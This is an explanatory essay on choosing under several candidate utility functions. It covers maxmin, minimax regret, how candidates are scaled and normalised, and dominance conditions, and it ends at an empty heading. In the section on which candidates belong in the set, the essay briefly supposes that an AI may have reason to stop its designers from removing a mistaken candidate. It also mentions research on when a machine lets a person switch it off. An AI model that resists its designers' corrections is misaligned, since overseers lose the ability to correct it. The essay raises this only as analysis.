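# Choosing with several candidate utility functions: maxmin, its rivals and the conflict with dominance

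## Agents that keep several candidate utility functions

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose among options, given what it believes and values. The standard theory describes the agent's values with a single utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for better. But some agents must choose with several functions, any of which may be the right one, and no agreed way of weighing them against each other. Economic theorists worked on this problem in the 1960s. Philosophers who write about value conflict and moral uncertainty also study versions of it, as do AI researchers who want to build machines that learn what people want.

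### Utility functions and lotteries

An assistant is booking a holiday for a client and can choose from three week-long trips: one to the mountains, one to a city, and one to a lakeside town with a few hills and museums. If the client cares mostly about mountains, a utility function for the client might assign 10 to the mountains, 0 to the city and 4 to the lakeside town.

The size of the numbers matters as well as their order, because the theory uses them to evaluate risk. A lottery, in the technical sense, is an option that yields different outcomes with known probabilities. A sure outcome is the special case with only one. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

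EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

A fair coin toss between the mountains and the city has an expected utility of ½·10 + ½·0 = 5. Under the standard theory, this client should therefore prefer the toss to getting the lakeside town for certain.

The usual argument that an agent's values fit into one utility function rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms, the agent always acts to maximise the expected value of some utility function. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two lotteries or count them as equal. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity requires that for any lottery ranked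 between two others, some mixture of those two be exactly as good as it. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same odds, never change which of the two the agent prefers. The theorem leaves the function's zero and unit open, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. This is harmless with one function but a difficulty with several, since a 10 on one need not mean as much as a 10 on another. For now, this section assumes a common scale.

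The axiom that matters most here is completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) develops a parallel to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory without this axiom. Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). Real people violate it, as they violate the others, but Aumann also found it hard to accept as a standard of rationality.

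A single utility function ranks every pair of options, so it cannot represent preferences that leave some pairs unranked, but a set of functions can. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that such a set exists, under a technical condition on the outcomes, whenever the preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness. The agent then finds A at least as good as B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's on every function in the set. If A's expected utility is higher on some functions and lower on others, the agent leaves the pair unranked.

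That construction begins with preferences and recovers a set. An agent can also begin with the set and need a rule that turns it into a choice. Its candidate set is the collection of all the functions it keeps in play, and each member is a candidate utility function. (AI researchers tend to say "reward function" when the function scores a machine's behaviour.)

### Three reasons for keeping a set

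The simplest reason to keep several candidate utility functions is ignorance. The client has settled tastes, but the assistant has never asked about them, so it doesn't know which function is right. Asking the client would settle the question. Moral uncertainty has the same structure for anyone who thinks that one moral theory is true, since a person torn between two theories has two functions, at most one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls people who interpret every apparent gap in value this way epistemicists. They hold that one option is always better than the other or the two are exactly equal, though people sometimes cannot tell which is the case.

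Sometimes, though, there seems to be nothing to find out, because the values themselves are indeterminate. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes Mira, who owns five marbles and five matchsticks and loves both. Someone offers her four matchsticks for two marbles. She prefers neither making the trade nor keeping what she has. She isn't indifferent either, because then the offer of a fifth matchstick would make her prefer the trade, and it doesn't.

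Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, calls a utility imprecise when no single number accurately characterises it. A person who has never eaten passion fruit may have no precise utility for eating one, and further thought will not supply it, because they lack the experience. This case falls between ignorance and indeterminacy, since there is no precise utility to discover yet, but tasting the fruit may create one. The imprecision seems harder to remove in another of Weirich's examples, where someone compares a hike along Hurricane Ridge with a performance of Beethoven's Ninth by the Chicago Symphony Orchestra and cannot rank them even by pleasure, because the pleasures are of different types.

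Isaac Levi built a general theory of choice around conflicts like these in *Hard Choices* (1986). He held that people often have to choose before they have balanced their values. He rejected the prevailing account, which assumed that a single ranking lay behind an agent's competing values, so that every conflict could be resolved. Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, goes further and argues that deciding under conflicting values reduces to deciding under indeterminacy.

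The functions may also belong to different people. For example, an assistant may have to book one trip for two clients who travel together, one for the mountains and one for the city. Economists treat this as the problem of a planner who combines individual preferences. Each individual may also hold several functions, which gives the planner a further reason to keep a set. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) study that case in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*. The familiar Pareto principle requires that if everyone finds A at least as good as B, so must the planner. It does not apply when some people prefer B and the rest reserve judgment. Kurata and Nakamura add the condition that if nobody finds A at least as good as B, the planner may not find it so either. Provided that all the functions agree on at least one pair of outcomes, they prove that this condition holds exactly when,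 for every way of picking one function from each person, the planner's set contains a weighted sum of the functions picked. The Pareto principle alone would allow the planner to drop a function that everyone finds plausible, but the added condition rules this out.

A theorem about sets of utility functions holds whatever the reason for having several, since it uses only the numbers. But what the numbers mean depends on that reason, so a rule that looks prudent in one case may look strange in another. Suppose the assistant books the mountain trip, worth 10 on one function and 0 on the other. If there is one client with settled but unknown tastes, the trip is either perfect or worthless, and everyone will soon know which. If there are two clients, it is perfect for one and worthless for the other, and no discovery will give the second a better week. If there is one client with indeterminate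 values, nobody will ever show that the booking was a mistake, because there was no fact about which function was right.

### A set is not a probability distribution

Why not give each candidate a probability and take an average? In ethics this approach goes by the name Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness. As Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, explains it, a person should handle uncertainty about morality in the way that expected value theory handles uncertainty about facts. (The approach has a trouble of its own, which is Baker's subject: a very improbable theory can dominate the decision if enough is at stake according to it.)

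Once an agent assigns probabilities to its candidate utility functions, the set reduces to a single function. If candidate 1 has probability p and candidate 2 has probability 1 − p, each outcome has utility p·u₁ + (1 − p)·u₂, and the agent maximises expected utility in the ordinary way.

A set without weights records only which functions are in play, not how likely or important each one is. It is also not equivalent to a fifty-fifty distribution, as the holiday example shows. Let the second candidate be the mirror image of the first: 0 for the mountains, 10 for the city and 4 for the lakeside town. If the first candidate has weight p and the second has weight 1 − p, the mountains are worth 10p, the city is worth 10(1 − p) and the lakeside town is worth 4. Either the mountains or the city is always worth at least 5, so an assistant who books the lakeside town as the best of the three cannot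 be averaging the two functions, whatever the weights.

Probabilities can be imprecise as well as utilities, and the two cases are easy to confuse. The standard example of an imprecise probability is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that black has a probability below one third and the second implies the same of yellow, yet together they must make two thirds. In the holiday case, by contrast, the odds of the coin are known exactly and the imprecision is in how much the outcomes are worth.

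The strength of the case for always requiring weights depends on why the agent has several candidate functions. It is strongest when one function is correct but the agent doesn't know which, because "the probability that candidate 1 is correct" then at least refers to something, and the agent can only justify not giving a number by citing a lack of evidence. When the agent's values are indeterminate, no candidate is correct, so there is no such probability to estimate. When the functions belong to two clients, a weight is a client's share of influence over the booking, and evidence about the clients' tastes can't determine what share is fair.

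### Machines that learn what people want

Dewey proposed uncertainty over utility functions as a design for AI systems in 2011. A reinforcement learning agent maximises a reward signal, and Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that such agents would often work at cross-purposes to people, whose goal is not to maximise that signal. Dewey's alternative was the value learner. According to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, a wiki page that quotes the central passage, the designers give the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that assigns each a probability in the light of the agent's interaction history, meaning everything it has observed and done. To evaluate an action, the agent goes through the histories h that might follow, values each one by averaging over the pool with the probabilities it would hold by then, and weights the result by how likely the action makes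 that history:

value(action) = Σₕ P(h | action) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

*Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, describes a drone that can deliver a sandwich to a person's workplace or home. The drone's pool of candidate utility functions could contain one that rewards delivery to the workplace and one that rewards delivery to the home, with their probabilities changing as the drone learns where the person is.

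Dewey's agent has a weight for each candidate utility function, so it averages over them. To provide those weights, the designers must meet a demanding condition and supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". If they can list plausible functions but cannot defend any probabilities for them, their agent has a set of candidates but no weights.

Later work also modelled the person, using assistance games in which a human and a machine share one utility function that only the human knows. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) restate the three principles behind this design: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Researchers used an early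 assistance game to study when a machine would let a person switch it off.

Standard assistance games assume that there is one utility function to learn, and common training methods assume much the same. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes this point about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons of a model's answers and then train the model to score well on it. Eckersley had objected in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that a single function causes problems when a system must pursue several objectives that do not reduce to one another. Benavoli and colleagues find a problem in how developers collect the data. Annotators must pick one of two answers and cannot report that the two are incomparable. An annotator who sees the same pair on another day may pick the other answer,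 and a machine that assumes complete preferences will treat the reversal as irrational.

### Four options and a puzzle

The rules for choosing with a candidate set are easiest to compare on a small example. The options are the mountains (X), the city (Y), the lakeside town (Z) and a fair coin toss between X and Y (C).

| Option | Value on candidate 1 | Value on candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
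| Y | 0 | 10 |
| Z | 4 | 4 |
| C (heads X, tails Y) | 5 (expected) | 5 (expected) |

The figures for C are averages. Nobody who chooses C ever receives (5, 5): heads brings (10, 0) and tails brings (0, 10).

A cautious agent prefers an option that is tolerable on both candidates to one that is excellent on one and worthless on the other. It therefore prefers Z to X and Z to Y, since X and Y could each be worth nothing. C has a higher expected value than Z on both candidates (5 versus 4), but it can only deliver X or Y, and the agent prefers Z to either.

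The case for C is that the agent can see that C has the higher expected value without knowing which candidate is right. An agent that takes Z turns down an option that every candidate ranks higher. If the agent faces the same choice a hundred times and the values add up, Z yields 400 on each candidate, while a fresh toss each time yields about 500 on each and has a roughly 94% probability of beating Z on both. But the tosses are this reliable only because heads and tails tend to even out over many tosses, which cannot happen with a single toss.

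The argument for Z is that an agent that chooses C knows, before the coin lands, that it will end up with something it likes less than Z. It hardly seems to matter that the agent doesn't know which thing it will be. Lederman makes the related complaint that expected values "forget" which good and bad results occur together. A toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0) also averages (5, 5), but it has a good chance of satisfying both candidates, while C has no chance of doing so.

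Each argument rests on a principle that seems almost undeniable. The argument for C uses unanimity, the principle that an agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility on every candidate utility function. The argument for Z uses outcome dominance, the principle that an agent prefers a sure outcome to a lottery if it prefers that outcome to everything the lottery could yield.

Lederman's Mira faces a milder version of this conflict. In what Lederman calls the Hard Game, she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles on heads, and gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks on tails, for an average gain of one of each. She would gladly accept one of each as a gift, but she prefers neither of the game's prizes to what she already owns. Her conflict is milder because she cannot rank her present holdings against either prize, whereas the cautious agent prefers Z to both X and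 Y. An agent has this sharper conflict whenever it prefers some sure compromise worth less than 5 on each candidate, even one worth 4.9, to both X and Y.

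## Choosing the candidates and putting them on a common scale

The lakeside town looks like a safe compromise because it scores 4 on both candidates, but comparing those scores requires a common scale. If a function u represents an agent's preferences over lotteries, so does a·u + b, for any positive number a and any number b. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) proves that no other function does.

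An agent with two functions can therefore change the unit (a) or the zero (b) of one without changing the other, and some rules then choose differently. Maxmin picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. For the mountains (X), the city (Y) and the lakeside town (Z), the lowest figures are 0, 0 and 4, so maxmin picks the lakeside town. Adding 10 to candidate 2 gives the mountains 10 and 10, the city 0 and 20, and the lakeside town 4 and 14. Maxmin then picks the mountains, although they still have the lowest utility under candidate 2.

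Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest worst shortfall. Adding a constant to a candidate doesn't change the choice, because the rule uses only differences within each candidate, but multiplying a candidate by a constant can. On the original figures, the worst shortfalls are 10 for the mountains, 10 for the city and 6 for the lakeside town, so the rule picks the lakeside town. If candidate 2 is multiplied by ten, they become 100, 10 and 60, and the rule picks the city.

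| Rule, choosing from X, Y and Z | Original figures | Add 10 to candidate 2 | Multiply candidate 2 by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Z | X | Z |
| Minimax regret | Z | Z | Y |
| Equal-weight average | X or Y | X or Y | Y |
| Maximality | X, Y or Z | X, Y or Z | X, Y or Z |
| V-admissibility | X or Y | X or Y | X or Y |

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) names two kinds of comparison between candidates. Maxmin needs level comparisons, which compare an option's value on one candidate with an option's value on another. Regret and averages need unit comparisons, which compare a gain on one candidate with a gain on another. Maximality rejects an option only if a single alternative beats it on every candidate. V-admissibility permits an option only if some candidate ranks it best or equal best. These two rules need neither kind of comparison because they depend only on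 how each candidate ranks the options, so for a fixed list of candidates they give the same answer on every scale.

A technical convention can also set the scale unnoticed. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a person's values by weights on the features of an outcome. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no ranking, so the weights can be scaled so that either they or their squares add up to 1. The choice doesn't matter for one person, but it can matter when comparing candidates. Suppose one candidate puts all its weight on one feature, and another divides its weight equally between that feature and a second. If the weights add up to 1, an outcome that scores 1 on both features is worth 1 under each candidate. If the squares add up to 1, it is worth 1 under the first candidate and about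 1.41 under the second.

### Ways of fixing the scale

An agent can set the zero point of each candidate utility function at what would happen without its intervention. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed this for systems that are meant to have little impact on the world. Every candidate gives 0 to the expected result of the AI shutting down immediately, and the AI then applies maxmin. Because it could shut down instead, the AI never follows a plan that it expects to score below 0 on any candidate.

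Suppose a week at home is worth 2 on candidate 1 and 6 on candidate 2. Measured relative to staying at home, the mountains score 8 and −6, the city −2 and 4, and the lakeside town 2 and −2. Even the coin toss scores 3 and −1. Each of these options is worse than staying at home on one of the candidates, so the client stays at home.

This protects the default even if the default is bad. The AI also has to predict what people would do without it, and how reliably it avoids expected losses depends on its information. The unit for each candidate also remains to be chosen. Suppose home is worth 0 on both candidates and the choice is between the lakeside town (4 and 4) and a trip to the coast (3 and 9). Maxmin picks the lakeside town. Halving candidate 2 leaves its zero in place, but the figures become 4 and 2 for the lakeside town and 3 and 4.5 for the coast, so maxmin picks the coast.

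Equal range fixes the zero and the unit together by giving the worst option 0 and the best option 1 on every candidate. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, the economist Kenneth Arrow credited the idea in 1951 to Abraham Kaplan, apparently from conversation. Ted Lockhart later applied it to moral theories and defended it as fair competition between them, much as an election gives each voter one vote. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses the objection, from Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli, that this is arbitrary, since one could instead equalise the distance from the average option to the worst, or to the best. Armstrong points out in *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* that the distance to the best at least has a natural meaning. It is how much utility an agent wholly ignorant of its own utility function would give up to discover it, since otherwise it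 could only choose at random.

Equal range can also make the choice depend on an option that nobody would take. If we add a week at a flooded campsite, worth −90 on candidate 1 and 0 on candidate 2, candidate 1's values span a range of 100. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the mountains score 1 on candidate 1 and 0 on candidate 2, the city 0.9 and 1, and the lakeside town 0.94 and 0.4. Maxmin and minimax regret both switch from the lakeside town to the city.

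The switch happens because the agent sets a new scale for each menu. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prove that any statistical method used this way can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. They prefer to set one scale across all the menus an agent might face, weighting each menu by its likelihood. In the book, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favor setting the scale separately for each menu, partly because nobody can survey every conceivable option.

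Their main objection to equal range is that it ignores everything between the extremes. Suppose Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from saving 10 billion lives down to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. She gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory that divides acts into permitted and forbidden, and forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. With equal ranges, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as the 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she must tell the truth, even if her confidence in absolutism were a millionth of one per cent.

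For theories that have no true exchange rate, they recommend equal variance instead. The agent subtracts the options' average value from each option's value and divides the result by the standard deviation. This is meant to give equally probable theories equal influence on the choice. A function that gives every option the same value has no influence, so one can measure a candidate's influence by its distance from such a function, and that distance corresponds to the standard deviation.

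But the variance depends on how one counts the options. In one of their examples, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two morally equivalent versions changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. Giving each option a size fixes this by letting the two versions together count for as much as the original, but someone has to choose the sizes. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) has a similar requirement, because variances can't be equalised until someone has chosen a distribution over actions.

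Giving the candidates equal say also ignores real differences in what is at stake. Baker imagines someone divided equally between Peter Singer's demanding view of what affluent people owe the poor and Dudeism, a self-styled religion that teaches people to take it easy. Far more seems to be at stake if Singer is right, yet normalisation gives the two views equal influence. Because fairness applies to people and not to hypotheses, equal say makes more sense for two clients who share a trip than for competing hypotheses about one client's tastes.

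If two candidates agree about the value of something, the agent can use it as a common unit. A client might enjoy a better hotel room equally whether they turn out to prefer mountains or cities, so the assistant could measure both candidates in room upgrades. Jacob Ross and Sepielli proposed versions of this for moral theories. But two theories can agree in several places, and those agreements can imply different exchange rates. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism, which adds up wellbeing, with a prioritarian theory that favours the worse off by taking the square root of each person's years of life. Both theories imply that saving two people in the same position is twice as good as saving one.

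Suppose a drug gives each person nine more years of life. If the patients have already lived 16 years, saving one of them is worth 9 on the utilitarian theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian theory. If they have lived 64 years, saving one is still worth 9 on the utilitarian theory but √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on the prioritarian theory. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second. Sepielli gave up the proposal because of this objection.

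*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) finds that several established ways of adding up people's utilities, including equal range, are the same sum with different choices of common unit. Each has its own axioms, but adopting any of them also means adopting an exchange rate between people's utilities. A shared judgement like the one about hotel rooms, where one exists, is evidence for a particular rate, whereas the statistical methods produce a rate even without evidence for it.

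### Indeterminate values within one theory

A moral theory may not give its options precise values. Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, calls the value a theory gives an option its choiceworthiness, and compares an imprecise value to the latitude of Chile. Chile's latitude is a range, from 17 to 56 degrees south, and no further research would reduce it to one number.

A set of functions seems the obvious way to represent such a theory. But a precise theory already corresponds to a set, since every function of the form a·u + b describes it equally well. A bare set therefore doesn't distinguish a theory with imprecise values from a precise theory written on many scales. Carr's solution is a set of sets, which she calls a super-representor. Each inner set U describes the indeterminacy on one scale, and the others come from applying the same change of scale to every member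 of U at once:

{ {a·u + b : u in U} : a > 0, b any number }

The holiday example shows why the same transformation has to apply to every candidate. Suppose the client's values are indeterminate between the two candidates. The mountains are then worth somewhere from 0 to 10, and the lakeside town is worth exactly 4. Doubling both candidates keeps this pattern, with the mountains worth somewhere from 0 to 20 and the lakeside town exactly 8. Adding 10 to candidate 2 alone changes it, because the mountains are then worth exactly 10 and the lakeside town somewhere from 4 to 14. These are different values, which is why maxmin makes a different choice.

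This makes the relative scale of the functions part of what a single theory holds, but it doesn't settle how to pair the functions of two imprecise theories. In Carr's example, an agent choosing between acts A and B has two equally probable theories, each with two functions, x and y. To calculate an expected value, the agent has to pair a function from one theory with a function from the other, and neither theory contains anything that favours one pairing over another. If x is paired with x and y with y, A has expected values of 4.5 and 0 and B has 1 and 2, so V-admissibility permits both acts and maxmin selects B. If each theory's x is paired with the other's y, A has 2.5 and 2 and B has 1.5 on both, so both rules select only A.

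The same device can represent an indeterminate exchange rate between two precise theories. The agent keeps one joint function for each acceptable rate and applies its rule to all of them. Theories that only rank options, without measuring how much better one is than another, are harder to accommodate. The sets of functions that represent them have no upper or lower bounds, so maxmin has no lowest value to use, and the rules that still work forbid very little.

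### What belongs in the set

A worst-case guarantee covers only the functions in the set. Suppose the client dislikes lakes, and the correct function gives 6 to the mountains, 6 to the city and 0 to the lakeside town. If the assistant never thought of that function, it still uses maxmin to book the lakeside town, whose worst score on the listed functions is 4, and the client gets the worst trip available. Taylor's AI has the same limit, since it guards only against losses on functions that somebody listed.

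Adding more candidate functions can paralyse the agent. Some people love crowds and others hate them, so a broad set might contain both a function v and its negative, −v. Suppose the status quo is set at 0 and a plan's score is its lowest expected value across the candidates. The score is then at most −|E[v]|, where E[v] is the plan's expected value on v. Any plan with a nonzero E[v] therefore scores below zero and is worse than doing nothing. Even a plan that doesn't affect v cannot score above zero, however well it does on every other candidate. Yet a gamble that might raise or lower v a great deal can still tie with doing nothing, provided that the gains and losses average out.

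One candidate placed too low on the scale can alone determine the result of a worst-case rule. For example, a third candidate might give the mountains −98, the city −97 and the lakeside town −99. It hardly distinguishes between the trips, but its figure is the lowest for each of them, so maxmin selects the city whatever figures the other two candidates assign. Measuring from the status quo removes an offset like this. But an AI can still spend most of its effort on a candidate whose figure is very hard to raise, because the lowest figure rises only when that candidate's does. If including that candidate was a mistake, the AI may also have a reason to stop its designers from removing it later.

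Adding an amplified copy of a candidate can change which option minimax regret selects. An amplified version of a moral theory ranks everything as the original does but multiplies all the stakes. Baker argues that an agent cannot rule out every extreme amplification, because each gives the same verdicts as the original for the same reasons, and only raw intuition counts against it. If the assistant adds a tenfold copy of candidate 2 to the original pair, minimax regret switches from the lakeside town to the city. The copy doesn't change which options maximality and V-admissibility permit. More generally, an extra candidate can only add to the options these two rules permit, but it can replace the option that maxmin or minimax regret selects.

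Including every possible combination doesn't avoid the problem of membership either. Carr describes someone divided equally between two theories. Both value happiness, but one also values generosity and the other fiscal responsibility, each to an indeterminate degree. A small gift for a friend shows some of both virtues, while the alternative produces slightly more happiness but shows neither. If every function in the set gives substantial weight to one virtue or the other, V-admissibility and maxmin both require the gift. Including every combination adds a function that gives little weight to either, so V-admissibility permits the alternative and maxmin requires it, even though the person is certain that one of the two virtues matters.

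### Adding weighted mixtures

An agent can also add every weighted mixture w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂, for w between 0 and 1, to its set of candidates. An even mixture would misdescribe a client who is certainly either a mountain person or a city person. But if the client's values are indeterminate between the two, a mixture is one way of settling them, and it seems no less legitimate than either extreme.

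Adding mixtures of the two candidates doesn't affect most of the rules. An option's expected utility on a mixture lies between its expected utilities on the two candidates, so its lowest expected utility stays the same and maxmin makes the same choice. Its regret on a mixture is never more than the weighted average of its regrets on the two candidates, so its largest regret also stays the same. Maximality is unchanged too, because an option that beats another on both candidates beats it on every mixture.

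Adding mixtures of the candidates does change which options are V-admissible. With only the two original candidates, the coin toss between the mountains and the city is not permissible, because neither candidate ranks it best. Adding the even mixture makes it permissible, because the mountains, the city and the toss are all worth 5 on that mixture. The lakeside town remains excluded, since no weighting of the two candidates ranks it best. A compromise worth 6 on both candidates would be permissible, since it would be best for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

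If the agent includes every mixture, V-admissibility still doesn't depend on the scale, because multiplying candidate 2 by 10 only changes which weights go with which rankings. If the agent includes only some mixtures, the scale matters again. Suppose w must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. On the original figures, the mountains are best for some of these weights and the city for others. After the multiplication, the mountains are worth at most 6 and the city at least 40 on every mixture in the set, so of those two trips only the city is permissible.

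## Dominance conditions a decision rule can be checked against

After choosing the candidate utility functions and their scale, the agent still has to choose a rule, and the rules compared so far disagree about the three trips. One way to test a rule is to check whether it respects dominance. A dominance condition covers cases in which one option seems better than another however the agent trades off risks or values, so we need a good reason to accept a rule that violates it.

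Five dominance conditions matter for an agent with a set of candidate utility functions. The checks below reuse the mountains (10, 0), the city (0, 10), the lakeside town (4, 4) and the coin toss between the mountains and the city. They also add a better hotel room, worth 1 under both candidate functions.

| Condition | What it requires | Numerical check |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | If every candidate gives one option a higher expected utility than another, the agent prefers that option. | The toss is worth (5, 5) and the lakeside town (4, 4), so the agent prefers the toss. |
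| Outcome dominance | If the agent prefers a sure outcome to everything a lottery could yield, it prefers that outcome to the lottery; likewise with the preferences reversed. | An agent that prefers (4, 4) to both (10, 0) and (0, 10) prefers the lakeside town to the toss. |
| Statewise dominance | If, in every state (such as heads or tails), the agent prefers what one option yields to what another yields, it prefers the first option. | With the better room, the toss yields (11, 1) on heads and (1, 11) on tails, which beats (10, 0) on heads and (0, 10) on tails. |
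| Stochastic dominance | The agent prefers a lottery that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of some. | The mountains with a 50% chance of the better room beat the mountains with a 25% chance of it. |
| Negative Dominance | The agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. | An agent that prefers neither (10, 0) nor (0, 10) to (4, 4) may not prefer the toss to the lakeside town. |

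Unanimity compares options candidate by candidate, whereas the other four conditions use only the agent's overall ranking. This difference is why the toss causes trouble. Neither candidate ranks the lakeside town above both of the other trips, so an agent that adopted either candidate's ranking could take the toss without violating outcome dominance. The conflict arises only when a cautious agent combines the two candidates into an overall ranking with the lakeside town on top.

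Outcome dominance is a special case of statewise dominance, because a sure outcome is the same in every state. Negative Dominance covers more cases than outcome dominance, since it also applies to an agent that cannot rank the lakeside town against the other trips. But it only forbids preferring the toss and does not require preferring the lakeside town.

Statewise dominance is safe only if the choice doesn't change the probabilities of the states. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, repeat Robert Nozick's warning about a fatalist who hears an air-raid siren. The fatalist reasons that they will either die in the raid or survive it, and that because the shelter is uncomfortable either way, they should stay out of it. This reasoning ignores that sheltering makes death less likely.

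### From states to probabilities

Stochastic dominance doesn't depend on which state brings which outcome. In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell derives it from two simpler ideas, using a game in which a card drawn from a shuffled deck decides who wins a scooter. A ticket that wins on any red card is at least as good as one that wins only on diamonds, because it wins whenever the diamonds ticket does. The red ticket loses whenever a clubs ticket wins. But clubs and diamonds are equally likely, so if only the probabilities matter, the clubs and diamonds tickets are equally good, and the red ticket is at least as good as either.

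But the usual definition goes wrong when the agent cannot rank some outcomes. In Russell's example, Inga wants good coffee and a calm place to write. One café offers both with probability 2/3, but with probability 1/3 it is shut and she gets neither. The other is equally likely to offer both, only coffee or only calm. Suppose the two candidate utility functions assign (10, 10) to both, (9, 8) to coffee alone, (8, 9) to calm alone and (0, 0) to neither. The first café then has an expected utility of about 6.7 on each function, and the second has 9 on each.

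The usual definition still favours the first café. For each outcome, it compares the chances of doing at least that well. For "both", the chance is 2/3 at the first café and 1/3 at the second. For "coffee alone" and "calm alone" it is 2/3 at each café, and for "neither" it is 1 at each. Russell's repair also compares the chances of getting an outcome in a set, for every set that includes everything at least as good as any of its members. The chance of getting at least one of the two good things is 2/3 at the first café and 1 at the second, so the first no longer dominates. With this repair, an agent that ranks outcomes only where its candidate utility functions agree cannot face a conflict between stochastic dominance and unanimity, because a lottery that dominates in the repaired sense never has a lower expected utility under any candidate.

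### Weak and strict versions

The statewise condition in the table is strict because it requires a preference in every state. The weak version replaces "prefers" with "finds at least as good" throughout. In a mixed version, the agent prefers one option to another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some state that might occur. This covers cases like a better room that comes only on heads. Unanimity and outcome dominance have the same variants. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) uses a weaker form of Negative Dominance, which forbids preferring one lottery to another only if no outcome of the first is at least as good as any outcome of the second.

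If an agent has complete preferences, "at least as good" and "not worse" are equivalent, so weak outcome dominance implies Negative Dominance. If the agent prefers neither the mountains nor the city to the lakeside town, then it finds the town at least as good as each of them. Weak outcome dominance then makes the town at least as good as the toss, so the agent can't prefer the toss, as Negative Dominance requires. But an agent with incomplete preferences can fail to prefer the mountains to the lakeside town without finding the town at least as good. Weak outcome dominance then doesn't apply, so Negative Dominance is a separate requirement.

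A rule can be complete and satisfy unanimity but still violate another condition. Maxmin ranks every option by a single number, but it violates outcome dominance because it gives the toss 5, the lakeside town 4 and each of the other trips 0. An agent that maximises the expected value of one weighted average of the candidate utility functions satisfies all five conditions.

### Opaque sweetening

The best-known case in which incomplete preferences separate these conditions is in *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010). A coin toss determines which of two closed boxes gets item A and which gets item B, and a dollar then goes into the right-hand box. The chooser has no preference between A and B, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't create a preference. Must the chooser take the box with the dollar?

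Let A be the mountains and B the city. With the better room, they become A+, worth (11, 1), and B+, worth (1, 11). Suppose the agent prefers one outcome to another only when both candidate utility functions assign the first a higher value.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | A+ (11, 1) | B+ (1, 11) | (6, 6) |
| Lottery 2 | B (0, 10) | A (10, 0) | (5, 5) |

If the coin lands heads, lottery 1's prize is better according to candidate 1, and lottery 2's is better according to candidate 2. If it lands tails, the reverse is true. Either way, the agent will have no preference between what it gets and what it would have got. But lottery 1 has the higher expected value on both candidates, so unanimity requires the agent to prefer it. Stochastic dominance also requires this, because both lotteries give a 50% chance of A or better and a 50% chance of B or better, but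 only lottery 1 gives any chance of A+ or B+.

Preferring lottery 1 doesn't violate Negative Dominance, because the agent prefers A+ to A, and lottery 1 can yield A+ while lottery 2 can yield A. These outcomes occur in different states, but that doesn't matter for Negative Dominance. Lederman takes this to be the main difference from Mira's Hard Game, in which she prefers neither prize to what she already has.

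A different principle permits an option if there is no state in which the agent would prefer what the alternative yields, so it allows the agent to choose lottery 2. Hare calls it Recognition, Bales and colleagues call it Competitiveness, and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Incommensurability Meets Risk*, calls it complementary dominance, the name used from here on. It implies Negative Dominance, as Tarsney and colleagues point out, but Negative Dominance does not imply it. Hare, Rabinowicz and Bader all reject complementary dominance. Bader argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that agents should use stochastic dominance even when they cannot compare some of the outcomes.

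### The case for taking the bonus

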